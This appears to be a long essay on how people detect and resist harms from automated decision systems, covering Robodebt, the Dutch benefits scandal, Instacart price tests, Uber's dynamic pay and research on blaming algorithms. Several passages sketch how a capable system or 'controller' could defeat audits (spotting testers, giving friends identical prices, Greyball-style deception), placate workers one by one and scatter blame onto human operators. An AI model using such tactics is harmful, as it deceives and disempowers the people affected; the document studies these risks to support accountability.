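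From 2013 a risk model helped choose whom to investigate by scoring applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later judged this use of personal data unlawful and discriminatory. It was the all-or-nothing rule, applied by officials and courts, that ruined the people the model selected.

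The cases became recognizable as a pattern partly because the tax authority had grouped some of them itself. In 2014, suspecting fraud, it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases and saw the same treatment in file after file. The National Ombudsman criticized the authority in 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws turned the affair into a national scandal in 2018 and 2019, about thirteen years after the first harsh demands.

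A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the whole government resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authority had wronged, and more to those who could show greater losses. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and officials had accepted more than 40,000 of them, but many claims for larger sums were still pending.

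### What staggering bought

Robodebt ran for about 1,600 days and raised debts against an average of some 270 people a day. That is roughly one new debtor a day in a city of 100,000, whereas students in an English town of that size would have learned of about 500 lowered grades in a single morning. At its average rate, Robodebt would have taken almost three years to affect as many people as there were grades lowered on results day. Even at the scheme's height, when the department was sending more than 20,000 letters a week by the minister's account, the number of letters sent each day was about 1 per cent of the number of lowered grades, and not every letter led to a debt.

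The English government withdrew its model on the fifth day. The Australian government took more than four years to withdraw Robodebt, but sending the letters out gradually explains only part of the difference. For the first eighteen months most people did not know that others had the same problem, partly because the letters were spread out and partly because there were fewer of them. After January 2017 anyone who read a newspaper could know, but the scheme lasted almost three more years. Officials concealed its weak legal basis during that time, and people on benefits had much less political influence than the parents of students about to enter university.

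The staggered timing of Robodebts did make it easier for the government to hold out. Students all needed their grades corrected before universities filled their places, so ministers faced a deadline. People with Robodebts were at different stages. Some had just opened a letter, some were looking for payslips, and others had paid two years earlier. They never all needed an answer in the same week, and the department could satisfy the most persistent of them individually.

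So the two governments delayed a public outcry for years but did not prevent it, and their systems harmed many more people in the meantime. The delay also made the eventual reckoning more expensive, because debts, injuries and evidence had piled up, though that may not deter a government that expects to be out of office by then.

These cases cannot show that staggered harm always comes to light. They are famous because the harm was discovered, and there may be others in which nobody ever compared the letters. Both also resulted from a single crude rule. Once a journalist or lawyer understood income averaging or the all-or-nothing demand, they could explain thousands of cases at once. A system that made a different kind of mistake with each person would have left them much less of a pattern to find.

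### Changes without a date

Gradual change may be harder to resist than a series of letters, because people's idea of what is normal changes with it. The best measurement of this comes from a study of social media posts about the weather. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed about two billion posts made by Twitter users in the United States between 2014 and 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with that county's temperatures in earlier years.

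People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the time of year, but they soon posted less if the same temperatures kept coming back. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judged what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years before. Even where people had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, they still felt the discomfort, and the general mood of their posts worsened.

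When people compare their situation with the recent past, a slow loss can only seem so large, however long it continues. Suppose a platform cuts its drivers' real pay by 2 per cent a year, and drivers compare their pay with what they earned five years earlier. After five years they feel about 10 per cent worse off. After twenty years they have lost a third of their original pay but still feel only about 10 per cent worse off. A controller who knew how far back people looked could choose a rate of decline that never alarmed them.

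People may remark on falling pay for longer than they remark on unusual weather, or for less time. Nobody is to blame for a warm February, so people may tire of mentioning it sooner than they would tire of mentioning an unfair employer. Drivers can also compare their pay with old payslips. But everyone in a county feels the same heat and can talk about it with the neighbours, while a driver may not know whether anyone else's pay has fallen. The two-to-eight-year figure is therefore only a rough guide outside the weather. The finding about mood probably matters more, because it suggests that discontent can persist after complaints stop, and that someone could revive it later.

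Presenting the same change differently can revive it. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people a town's climate history either as a graph of winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly, or as a record of whether the local lake froze each winter. Both versions reflected the same warming. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. Follow-up experiments suggested that the lake record had a greater effect because its yes-or-no format made people perceive a sudden break, even though the underlying change was gradual.

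Campaigners could use the same method against a slow decline in pay or service. They might ask whether a driver earned the minimum wage in a given week, or whether a person read a job application. The Amato case similarly reduced hundreds of thousands of different Robodebt sums to the single question of whether a debt rested on averaging. But Liu and colleagues tested how serious people thought a change was, not whether they would act on it. They also gave people the data. Anyone can see whether a lake has frozen, but the company that sets drivers' pay also holds most of the records.

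Slow decline produces some yes-or-no facts on its own. A driver whose pay has been slipping for years eventually misses a car payment, and a shop that an online marketplace ranks a little lower each month eventually closes. These events have dates and disrupt daily life in the way Snow and his colleagues described, but they happen to different people in different years. Somebody then has to collect the cases, as the legal centres and González Pérez did, but without a government letter showing what the cases have in common.

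## Individual prices and individual pay

Personalized prices and wages don't have to follow a common formula like the one used to calculate the Robodebts. A system may overcharge two customers for different reasons, and neither can detect the overcharge from her own bill.

### Allies who cannot find each other

The law professor Miller gives the fullest argument that this would prevent people from uniting, in *Coalitions of the Scammed*. Miller points out that every society has had to decide which business practices it will tolerate. In many places a shop may offer pensioners a discount but could get into legal trouble for offering one to good-looking customers. People drew such lines by arguing and campaigning. To do that, those who had lost out had to know that they had, know why, and work together for change. Miller argues that hidden profiling prevents all three.

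Suppose an airline's software infers from a woman's browsing that her father has just died and that she is too upset to compare prices, so it adds 5 per cent to her fare. The fare looks normal to her. If she hears that someone else paid less, she will probably assume he booked on a better day. Even if she suspects profiling, she has no reason to connect the fare with her father's death, and she cannot find the other bereaved customers who paid extra. Miller describes such groups as "latent coalitions". His own examples include people whom software labels distracted or sad.

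A price is at least a number that customers can compare with other prices. Companies can use similar models to decide how long a caller waits on hold or whether a customer gets a refund, and a caller who has waited twenty minutes has no published figure to compare that with.

Miller admits that he can only sketch the groups who might be losing out, because companies hide these tools. This secrecy makes his argument hard to test, since an absence of known victims of bereavement pricing could mean either that companies hide the practice well or that they don't use it.

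He is also describing people who campaign for themselves, but somebody else can start the process for them. *Incognito Consumer Harm*, a law article about wrongdoing that companies design to go unnoticed, argues that the usual triggers for enforcement fail in such cases because victims do not complain. Discovery depends more on leaks, hacks and whistleblowers. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly recorded video in people's homes.

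### Filling the same cart

In September 2025 three American organizations tested whether people buying groceries online were seeing different prices without knowing it. They were Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank; Consumer Reports, which tests products; and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet. They chose Instacart, the largest service in North America for ordering from supermarkets. In 2022 Instacart had bought Eversight, which makes software for experimenting with prices.

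In the study reported in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers joined video calls, and researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their carts at the same time. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. One group did this together in a conference room in Washington. In all, 437 people sent in prices from five stores, but many of the files were incomplete, so the researchers analysed 193.

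About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and in the worst cases 23 per cent. One Washington supermarket had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. A full cart from a Seattle store came to $114.34 for 8 per cent of the shoppers, while others saw totals of up to $123.93. In one test everybody saw ketchup at $4.99, but the app showed it as discounted from $5.29 for some shoppers and from $5.59 for others.

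Instacart had disclosed the experiments to retailers on its website, where it said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible. Customers placed nearly 300 million orders in 2024, and any two customers could have compared prices, but the differences became a public issue only after an organized test. According to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026), Instacart ended the tests in December 2025, within two weeks of the report's publication and while the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, was investigating the company.

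This was probably not personalization, however. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data, and the results are consistent with that. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and, where they had asked, past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily have been chance. So the test answers part of Miller's argument by showing that people can uncover a hidden price difference when someone organizes the comparison, but it doesn't show that they could uncover a hidden profile.

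The study's best-known figure, about $1,200 a year, is the gap between a household that always gets the most expensive cart and one that always gets the cheapest. Carts varied by about 7 per cent, and the figure is 7 per cent of the $17,424 that Instacart says a household of four spends on groceries in a year. If a company assigns prices at random in short tests, the same household will sometimes pay more than its neighbours and sometimes less, and much of the difference will cancel out over a year. If the company instead used a profile that put the same household in the most expensive group every week, it would cost that household the full amount.

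### What ten shoppers can find out, and what takes thousands

If a shop shows a higher price to a third of its customers, chosen at random, ten customers who compare prices will notice a difference about 98 times in 100. They will miss it only if all ten have the same price. The chance that all ten see the lower price is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent, and the chance that all ten see the higher one is close to zero. Three friends comparing prices would notice a difference two times in three.

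Now suppose the shop does use profiles. It shows the higher price to 32.5 per cent of customers without some trait, such as a recent bereavement, and to 37.5 per cent of those with it. Ten customers will still see that prices differ, but they can't tell that the trait has anything to do with it. To establish that, researchers need a group of people with the trait and a group without it, each of about this size:

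n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- *n* is the number of people in each group.
- *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of the two groups that see the higher price.
- 1.96 limits false alarms to one in 20 when the trait makes no difference.
- 0.84 gives the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is really there.

With shares of 0.325 and 0.375, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.454 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,400 people in each group. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

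| Share seeing the higher price, without the trait and with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 45% | about 85 |
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
| 32.5% and 37.5% | about 1,400 |
| 34% and 36% | about 8,900 |

If the 193 people in the Instacart analysis were split evenly into two groups, a test would reliably detect only a gap of about 19 percentage points or more. The comparison is rough, because Groundwork Collaborative looked at average prices across many items. But it suggests the study could have missed a moderate amount of profiling.

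Researchers also have to guess which trait to test. If they try 100 traits that make no difference, they should expect about five to appear to matter by chance. To guard against that, they need about 3,400 people in each group instead of 1,400. Testing rare traits requires recruiting even more people. If one customer in a hundred has recently lost a relative, researchers would have to recruit about 140,000 volunteers to find 1,400 who have.

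An effect this hard to detect is also fairly small. If the higher price is 7 per cent above the lower one, a customer who is five percentage points more likely to be charged it pays 0.35 per cent more on average, or about $61 a year on Instacart's grocery bill. To take more from the same people, a company would have to treat them more differently, which would make it easier to catch. Still, a million such households would together lose $61 million a year, and one household might have many small losses, in its rent, insurance and air fares as well as its groceries.

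### How a system could defeat comparison

In Instacart's tests, people sitting in the same room saw different prices. A more capable system could use data on who knows whom to give everyone in a circle of friends the same price, so they would find no differences when they compared. The company would lose some revenue because friends differ in what they are willing to pay, but it might not lose much, since friends often have similar incomes and tastes.

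Strangers would still see different prices, which is why consumer groups recruit volunteers from all over the country. A system could try to detect these volunteers, since dozens of people who fill identical carts in the same hour and buy nothing do not look like ordinary customers. It could then show them all the same price.

Uber did something similar to inspectors in cities where its service was illegal or restricted. It used location, payment details and other clues to identify them, then showed them an app full of cars that did not exist. *The New York Times* revealed the program, called Greyball, in March 2017 after current and former employees described it. The inspectors might never have discovered it by comparing screens.

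Researchers can also create fake customers who differ in only one respect, which avoids the need for thousands of volunteers. Hannák and colleagues used both real people and fake accounts in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), and found personalized prices or search results on nine of the 16 sites they examined. A system that knows its customers well might spot the fakes, since a new account has no history of routine purchases or password resets.

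Receipts are harder to get around, because a customer who really pays has to see the real price, and the company cannot know in advance which customers will later give their receipts to a researcher. Thousands of receipts for the same box of cereal would expose most kinds of price profiling, if the customers also supplied information about themselves. Collecting receipts works much less well for insurance, loans or holidays, because a system can vary the product along with the price so that no two customers buy quite the same thing. Receipts also don't show how long a customer spent on hold.

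### Laws against individual prices

The political reaction to personalized pricing, which opponents call surveillance pricing, suggests that people can organize without first discovering their own losses. American legislators considered at least a dozen bills to restrict the practice in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. Both Republicans and Democrats attacked it at a Senate hearing that summer.

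New York's first step was a 2025 law requiring companies that set prices this way to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) notes that retailers challenged the law on free-speech grounds and lost. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. But customers can't learn from the notice which data the company used, or whether using it raised or lowered their price.

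Several states then banned surveillance pricing. Maryland was the first, in April 2026, though its law covers only grocery stores and activists called it toothless. EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) reports that Connecticut followed, and that the New York legislature passed a ban in early June. On 23 July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban that takes effect in August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*.

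Neither of the two largest states to attempt a ban had enacted one by late November. California's bill passed both houses but failed because the Assembly did not hold a required final vote before the session ended on 31 August. New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop businesses from using data such as purchase history, location or income to set individual prices. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to decide on it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), and had not signed it by 24 November.

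By then the Business Council of New York State had launched a six-figure campaign against the bill (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The council argues that the wording would prevent companies from offering certain discounts to individual customers. The state attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes that reading. The argument about discounts matters for solidarity because personalization benefits some people, and a company can enlist them against those it harms, as rulers do in models of divide and rule.

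*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New York city council approved its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, without waiting for the governor and a month after Seattle. The mayor has said he will sign it. According to *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026), the city's version also lets consumers ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how. If businesses answer honestly, a consumer could learn from one request what would otherwise take a survey of thousands.

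Most people who supported these laws did not know whether they had paid more themselves. In a poll distributed by a union opposed to surveillance pricing, 68 per cent of Americans worried that the practice would raise grocery costs, and 5 per cent thought companies used it to lower them. People can object to the practice because they might be targets, so almost everyone has the same complaint even if the software treats each of them differently. This is a limited way around the obstacle Miller describes. The bans cover prices but not the waiting times and refunds that also concern him, and a bereaved customer who has already overpaid still doesn't know it.

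The Instacart study gave supporters of the bans a figure to cite. When she signed New Jersey's ban, Governor Mikie Sherrill said that a family could spend $1,200 more a year "just because of an invisible algorithm", according to WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*. Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois had already proposed bans when the study appeared, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun looking into the practice in 2024.

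The bans might not have stopped the tests the study exposed, because they apply to prices based on personal data and Instacart said it had used none. New York's bill would still let companies vary prices by algorithm without using data about the individual customer. The public had seen evidence of random variation but demanded protection from profiling, which would be the more serious threat to most people.

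### Couriers who protested without a workplace

Pay would probably be harder for a controller to individualize quietly than prices. A fall in income matters more to most people than a few dollars on groceries, and workers for the same platform wait outside the same restaurants and airports, where they can compare pay.

*A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (Bessa et al., 2022), written for the International Labour Organization, counted 1,271 protests by ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020. Pay was the most common cause. Trade unions were important in some regions, but much of the impetus came from workers organizing themselves, even though they had no shared workplace and were managed by an app.

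In one respect, organizing was easier in those years, because when a platform pays everyone by the same formula, as Uber then did in Britain, a rate cut reaches every driver in a city at once. The count cannot show what happens when each worker's pay changes differently, and it leaves out platforms whose workers stayed quiet.

In *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei compared two groups of food-delivery couriers in China, drawing on 68 interviews, fieldwork and 87 strikes and protests. Some couriers worked regular shifts through a local contractor, an arrangement she calls a service platform. Others worked for gig platforms, where they logged in when they liked and dealt mainly with the app. Software closely directed both groups. The gig couriers were more likely to see their work as exploitative and to organize against it, even though they were more isolated.

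Lei attributes this to how the platforms organized the work. Couriers on service platforms also resented the software, but their contracts and local managers contained the resentment and gave them less reason and less opportunity to protest. Gig platforms had nothing similar to contain it. The company could change the terms on its own, and couriers had little besides the app for raising complaints, so they complained to one another.

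This counts against the idea that isolating workers is enough to keep them quiet. It also suggests that a capable system might placate them individually. If a courier who complains about a low payment promptly gets an apology and a small extra payment, he has less reason to raise the matter in a group chat. The service platforms in Lei's study needed people to calm things down. AI systems could perhaps do this for every courier at once, settling each complaint on different terms.

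### Uber's dynamic pay

Uber used to pay its drivers in Britain by a common formula. It calculated fares from the distance and duration of the trip and kept a fixed share, 20 per cent and later 25, so a driver on the later terms received £15 from a £20 fare. In early 2023 Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and the passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently from trip to trip. If Uber keeps half of a £20 fare, the driver gets £10.

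The driver can't see this happen, because the app does not show him what the passenger paid and Uber bars drivers from asking. A low offer may mean that the trip is cheap or that Uber is keeping more of the money. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the factors behind each price, including location, time and the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber has not disclosed the others, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the variation comes from personalization and how much from the trip alone.

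Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. In the year after the change, Uber's median share of the fare rose, and on some trips Uber took up to 50 per cent. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour. Drivers spent more of their time waiting unpaid for the next job. Past trips also became a poor guide to the pay for similar ones.

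Uber has said that its share remained stable for many years, and that very high figures do not persist when averaged over a week. The drivers in the study had volunteered through an organization that campaigns for them, so they may not be typical. Comparing one year with another also cannot separate the effect of the new system from other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. That doubt applies mainly to hourly earnings. Uber's larger share of each fare is easier to attribute to the company, because it sets both the fare and the pay.

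A small number of drivers earned more per hour than before, and the gap between drivers widened. This could have divided them, since a driver who is doing well may take it as proof of his own skill, and Binns and colleagues cite research suggesting that many platform workers see themselves as entrepreneurs. But drivers can object to the same secrecy and protest together even if they earn very different amounts and haven't lost equally. British drivers opposed dynamic pricing because they could no longer tell how Uber calculated their pay or what it kept. In the United States, where Uber had also moved away from paying by time and distance, Uber and Lyft drivers in about ten cities chose Valentine's Day in 2024 as a common date for a protest, refusing airport trips for part of the day to demand better pay.

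### Pooling records and going to court

A driver can see from his own records that his income has fallen, but not whether Uber is treating other drivers the same way. To find that out, drivers have to combine their records. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, has helped hundreds of them do this. Its founder, James Farrar, was one of the drivers who took Uber to court over their legal status and won in the Supreme Court in 2021. The drivers in that case had earned different amounts, but they all had the same status, so one ruling could settle the question for everyone. The court agreed that they were workers, entitled to the minimum wage, and that their working time included time spent logged in and available for a trip.

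Drivers can get their records because British and European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Each driver signs a document that lets Worker Info Exchange request the data for them. Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files, which few drivers could make sense of alone. Binns and colleagues wrote software to clean and join the files, removed names and other identifying details, and worked out with drivers and organizers what to measure.

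For example, Uber counts a driver as working from when he accepts a job until he drops the passenger off. The researchers calculated hourly pay both this way and under the broader definition the courts had upheld.

Workers can provide more data than customers. Each volunteer in the Instacart study contributed one cart, whereas the average Uber driver contributed about 5,800 trips. With so many observations, researchers can detect much smaller changes. The records also come from Uber's own systems, so the company would have to falsify them to hide a pattern. Because they cover real drivers who have already been paid, a system's ability to recognize testers is of little use if any worker can share their records afterwards.

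When the researchers showed 15 drivers graphs of monthly pay, some said the trends would help them decide whether to keep working for Uber. Leaving may be sensible for a driver, but the campaign then loses one of its better-informed members.

Other drivers have gone to court. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, ordered the company to tell a group of drivers more about its automated decisions. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange threatened a collective claim over dynamic pay itself, citing the Oxford findings in support. Such a claim faces a difficulty that the case about legal status did not, because drivers need to show that Uber did the same unlawful thing to all of them, although they have lost different amounts and a few have gained. The way Uber uses their data may give them a common legal question despite these differences.

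American workers mostly lack a comparable right to their data, so they have had to collect it themselves. In 2020 workers at Shipt, a grocery delivery company, suspected that a new pay formula had cut their earnings. They sent screenshots of their pay to a tool that the researcher Dan Calacci had built with them, which extracted the figures and added them up. About 40 per cent of those who took part were earning less. Without the tool, a worker whose pay had fallen could have met many colleagues whose pay had not, and concluded that she was having a bad month.

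Calacci later worked on FairFare, a similar project for ride-hailing drivers, and campaigners in Colorado used its data to support a 2024 law that makes the companies disclose more about fares and pay. In December 2024, Uber began showing drivers in Britain its average share of fares for each week. It still does not break the figure down by trip, so a driver who thinks Uber cheated him on a particular trip has to request his data and find the trip in the files.

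## Who gets the blame

Uber drivers at least know which company's app sets their pay. Someone who fails to get a flat or a job because of an AI system may not know which company built it, or even that software was involved, so she may blame bad luck or herself.

In their 1981 article *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat divided the path to a legal dispute into three stages called naming, blaming and claiming. *Social psychology and the emergence of disputes* defines naming as seeing an experience as an injury, blaming as deciding that some person or body is responsible for the injury and obliged to put it right, and claiming as demanding that they do so. People can drop out at any stage. A man whose job applications keep failing may never suspect unfair treatment, or may suspect it but not know which employer or software firm to accuse.

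Other people also influence how far someone gets. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the framework, stresses the influence of the institutions around the injured person and the people she talks to about the problem. Many Australians with Robodebts probably named the injury and blamed someone for it only after reading that others had received the same letter.

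In *Talking Politics* (1992), based on discussions of the news among 37 groups of working people, the sociologist William Gamson argued that movements depend on an "injustice frame", a shared way of seeing a situation that makes people indignant. He thought indignation requires human agents, such as officials or companies, who caused the harm through greed, malice or indifference. People who go hungry because of a drought have no one to be angry with unless, for example, officials sold the grain reserve. On this view, blaming software would be useful to a controller, because software can cause harm without having a motive.

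### Unpaid wages in Russia

In the 1990s many Russian employers, including the state, went months without paying their workers. According to Javeline's *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), they owed about $10 billion at the peak, and the problem had affected some 70 per cent of the workforce. The missing pay was obvious, and people at the same factory often went unpaid together, yet relatively few workers protested.

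Javeline, a political scientist, thought people were less likely to protest when they could not tell whom to blame. Factory managers could say that the government or their customers had not paid them, while the government could accuse managers of misusing the money, and both could be right. She tested this with a nationwide survey of 2,026 adults in 1998. People who could name a specific culprit, or a specific person or body able to solve the problem, were substantially more likely to have joined strikes and protests.

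A single survey cannot show whether workers formed firm opinions about blame before or after they protested. A worker who hears speeches at a rally about who is guilty may go home with a firmer opinion. The general confusion about blame seems to have made protest rarer, but some workers protested anyway, including the coal miners who blocked railways in May 1998.

Javeline also reported in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (2003) that organizers had more effect on people whose ideas about blame were vague. This is a risk for a controller who relies on confusion, since people with no culprit in mind may be the most willing to accept one from an organizer.

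### Are people less angry at machines?

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people forgive software more easily than they forgive a person. In the main experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings. Some read that a human recruiter had done the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when the recruiter did the screening and 61 when the algorithm did.

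The difference was 0.42 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the recruiter would be angrier about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups didn't differ. The original sample of 240 showed no statistically significant gap, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people and then did so. Five further experiments found gaps of between 0.26 and 0.80 of a standard deviation. The smallest came from the largest and most representative sample, about 1,500 people in Britain.

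People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the recruiter, and this belief statistically accounted for the gap in outrage, much as Gamson's argument implies. Ignorance of technology did not explain the gap. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, it was largest for those who claimed to know the most about AI.

But protesters usually put pressure on a company, and the company gained less from using software. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured people's outrage at the company itself. Before people heard about any discrimination, their outrage was 24 points at a company that screened applicants by algorithm and 11 at one that used a recruiter. Afterward the scores were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. When people compared the two companies side by side and gave general ratings of blame and punishment, they were slightly easier on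 the one with the algorithm.

An organizer could also restore the missing anger by drawing attention to the people behind the software. When participants learned that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, they were as outraged as they were at a human recruiter. They were much less outraged when it came from a firm founded by women that paid men and women equally.

Courts may be more forgiving than protesters. In the last experiment, men rated how far they would hold the company liable for intentional discrimination. They gave 49 points when an algorithm had screened the applicants and 67 when a recruiter had. But the law required proof of intent, so the lower score may reflect a reasonable reading of the law.

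These participants were all judging a harm done to somebody else. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied people whom the decision affected. At a German university, 329 students in 39 courses received coursework topics through the same process, but some believed their lecturer had chosen the topic and others believed an AI had. Their outrage, trust and sense of fairness depended on whether they liked the topic, not on who they thought had chosen it. An unwelcome topic is a very small harm compared with a lost university place, so the comparison deserves little weight, but the result fits the behaviour of the exam students, whose anger began with their grades.

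Public bodies may not reduce their blame by automating decisions either. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by staff. The childcare benefits scandal may have made the Dutch unusually unforgiving. Respondents assigned less responsibility to an organization when an outside supplier had developed the algorithm than when the organization had built its own. So a government that wants to avoid blame may gain more from outsourcing the development of an algorithm than from automating the decision.

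*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a 2022 conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, reported the opposite. Across four studies, 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the conflicting results. The reaction probably depends on details of the story, and perhaps on what people have recently heard about AI. Automation seems to soften bystanders' anger in some circumstances, but a controller could not count on it.

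### The mutant algorithm

On 26 August 2020, nine days after the government dropped the exam-grading model, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase suggested that the software had gone wrong by itself, but it had carried out a policy.

In *The algorithm will screw you*, Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) studied 18,239 tweets from 12 August to 3 September to see whom people blamed. They mainly analysed the grammar, to see who or what people presented as doing the harm. In the first days, people usually blamed the algorithm, and one widely shared tweet described it as "ruining lives". Later, people more often blamed Ofqual, its chair or the government.

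After Johnson's remark, most of the blame still went to him and his government, and the tweets were more negative that day than on any other in the period. The day's most popular tweet, with 5,884 likes, asked who had set the algorithm's parameters and who had failed to ask the right questions, and answered "ministers!" each time.

We cannot tell from the tweets what share of the public blamed whom. Heaton and colleagues searched only for phrases containing the word "algorithm", so they missed anyone who criticized the education secretary without using that word. The grammatical subject of a tweet is also only a rough guide to whom its writer blamed. A parent who writes that the algorithm failed his daughter may know that ministers ordered it. Many people also blamed the software and its owner together by calling it "Ofqual's algorithm" or "the government's algorithm".

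The government had already given way when Johnson made this excuse, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have slowed the protest if he had used it on results day. The excuse may still have helped ministers. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant in the education department both left their jobs within weeks, while Williamson, the education secretary, kept his for another year.

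### Finding a cause and finding a target

Most of the students who blamed ministers did so without working out how the model produced their grades. The term "attributable" in the argument from the four features combines the question of whether people can trace what caused a harm with the question of whether they can find somebody to put pressure on.

Suppose a letting agent rejects a woman's application for a flat. The agent relied on a screening service, which used an AI company's model to score records from a data broker. One record was out of date, the model gave it too much weight, and the agent ignored her explanation. Each firm can truthfully say that she would have got the flat if one of the others had done its job properly. She is unlikely to discover any of this, since, as Tech Policy Press' *How algorithmic systems automate inequality* points out, rejected applicants rarely get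 access to the score that ruled them out. But she knows who the letting agent is and can protest outside its office.

A plaintiff normally has to show what the defendant did, but protesters need only a target that could put things right and has something to lose. Javeline's survey allowed for this by counting people who named someone to solve the problem as well as those who named someone to blame.

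Movements have often chosen targets on this basis. In 1960, when black students were sitting in at Woolworth's lunch counters in the American South, their supporters picketed the chain's stores in northern cities. The northern stores already served black customers, but they had sales to lose and belonged to a company that could change its policy in the South. In the 1990s, campaigners against sweatshops concentrated on Nike, although its contractors owned the factories. Nike at first said the contractors were responsible for conditions there, but in 1998 it promised to raise the minimum age for workers and improve the air in the factories that made its shoes.

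The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010) studied such campaigns in Indonesia by comparing wages at targeted factories with wages elsewhere. They found that the campaigns led to large increases in real pay, though smaller plants also became more likely to close. The chain of contractors gave Nike little protection, because the campaigners did not care which company had signed the employment contracts.

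### Many suppliers and a few famous names

AI systems could scatter blame more widely than Nike's contractors did, but blame often falls on whoever is nearest. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system share responsibility for a moral failure at work, observers shift responsibility towards the person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", a term that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also uses. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision and protects the passengers.

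In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators criticized both the company's safety culture and the driver who was supposed to be monitoring the car, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A controller could arrange something similar by having a junior employee sign off on every automated decision.

Blame can also fall on the person using the system. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) asked people about scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and in every scenario some of them faulted the user. They said the user should have understood the system's limits or switched to a different system. More experienced users often blamed poor instructions. Someone who loses money by following an AI adviser might blame herself in the same way, which would leave her with nobody to make a claim against.

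Other evidence suggests that people blame the developer however much they blame the user or the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants' average blame for the human involved was 88 in one condition and 36 in the other, while their blame for the AI system was 49 and 68. Their blame for the developer was 78 and 82, which were not significantly different. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reviews earlier research which found that people hold both developers and users responsible when machines cause harm, but expect developers to pay more. Developers can be easier to blame when they are famous. When the chatbot Grok posted extremist messages on X in 2025, people immediately directed their outrage at Elon Musk's company xAI.

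Whom people blame for a harm will probably depend on whose name they see. If the harm comes from a famous company's own product, they will blame that company. If it comes through an employer, a landlord or a clinic, they will tend to blame that organization at first, so the blame will be spread across thousands of organizations even when all of them use the same supplier.

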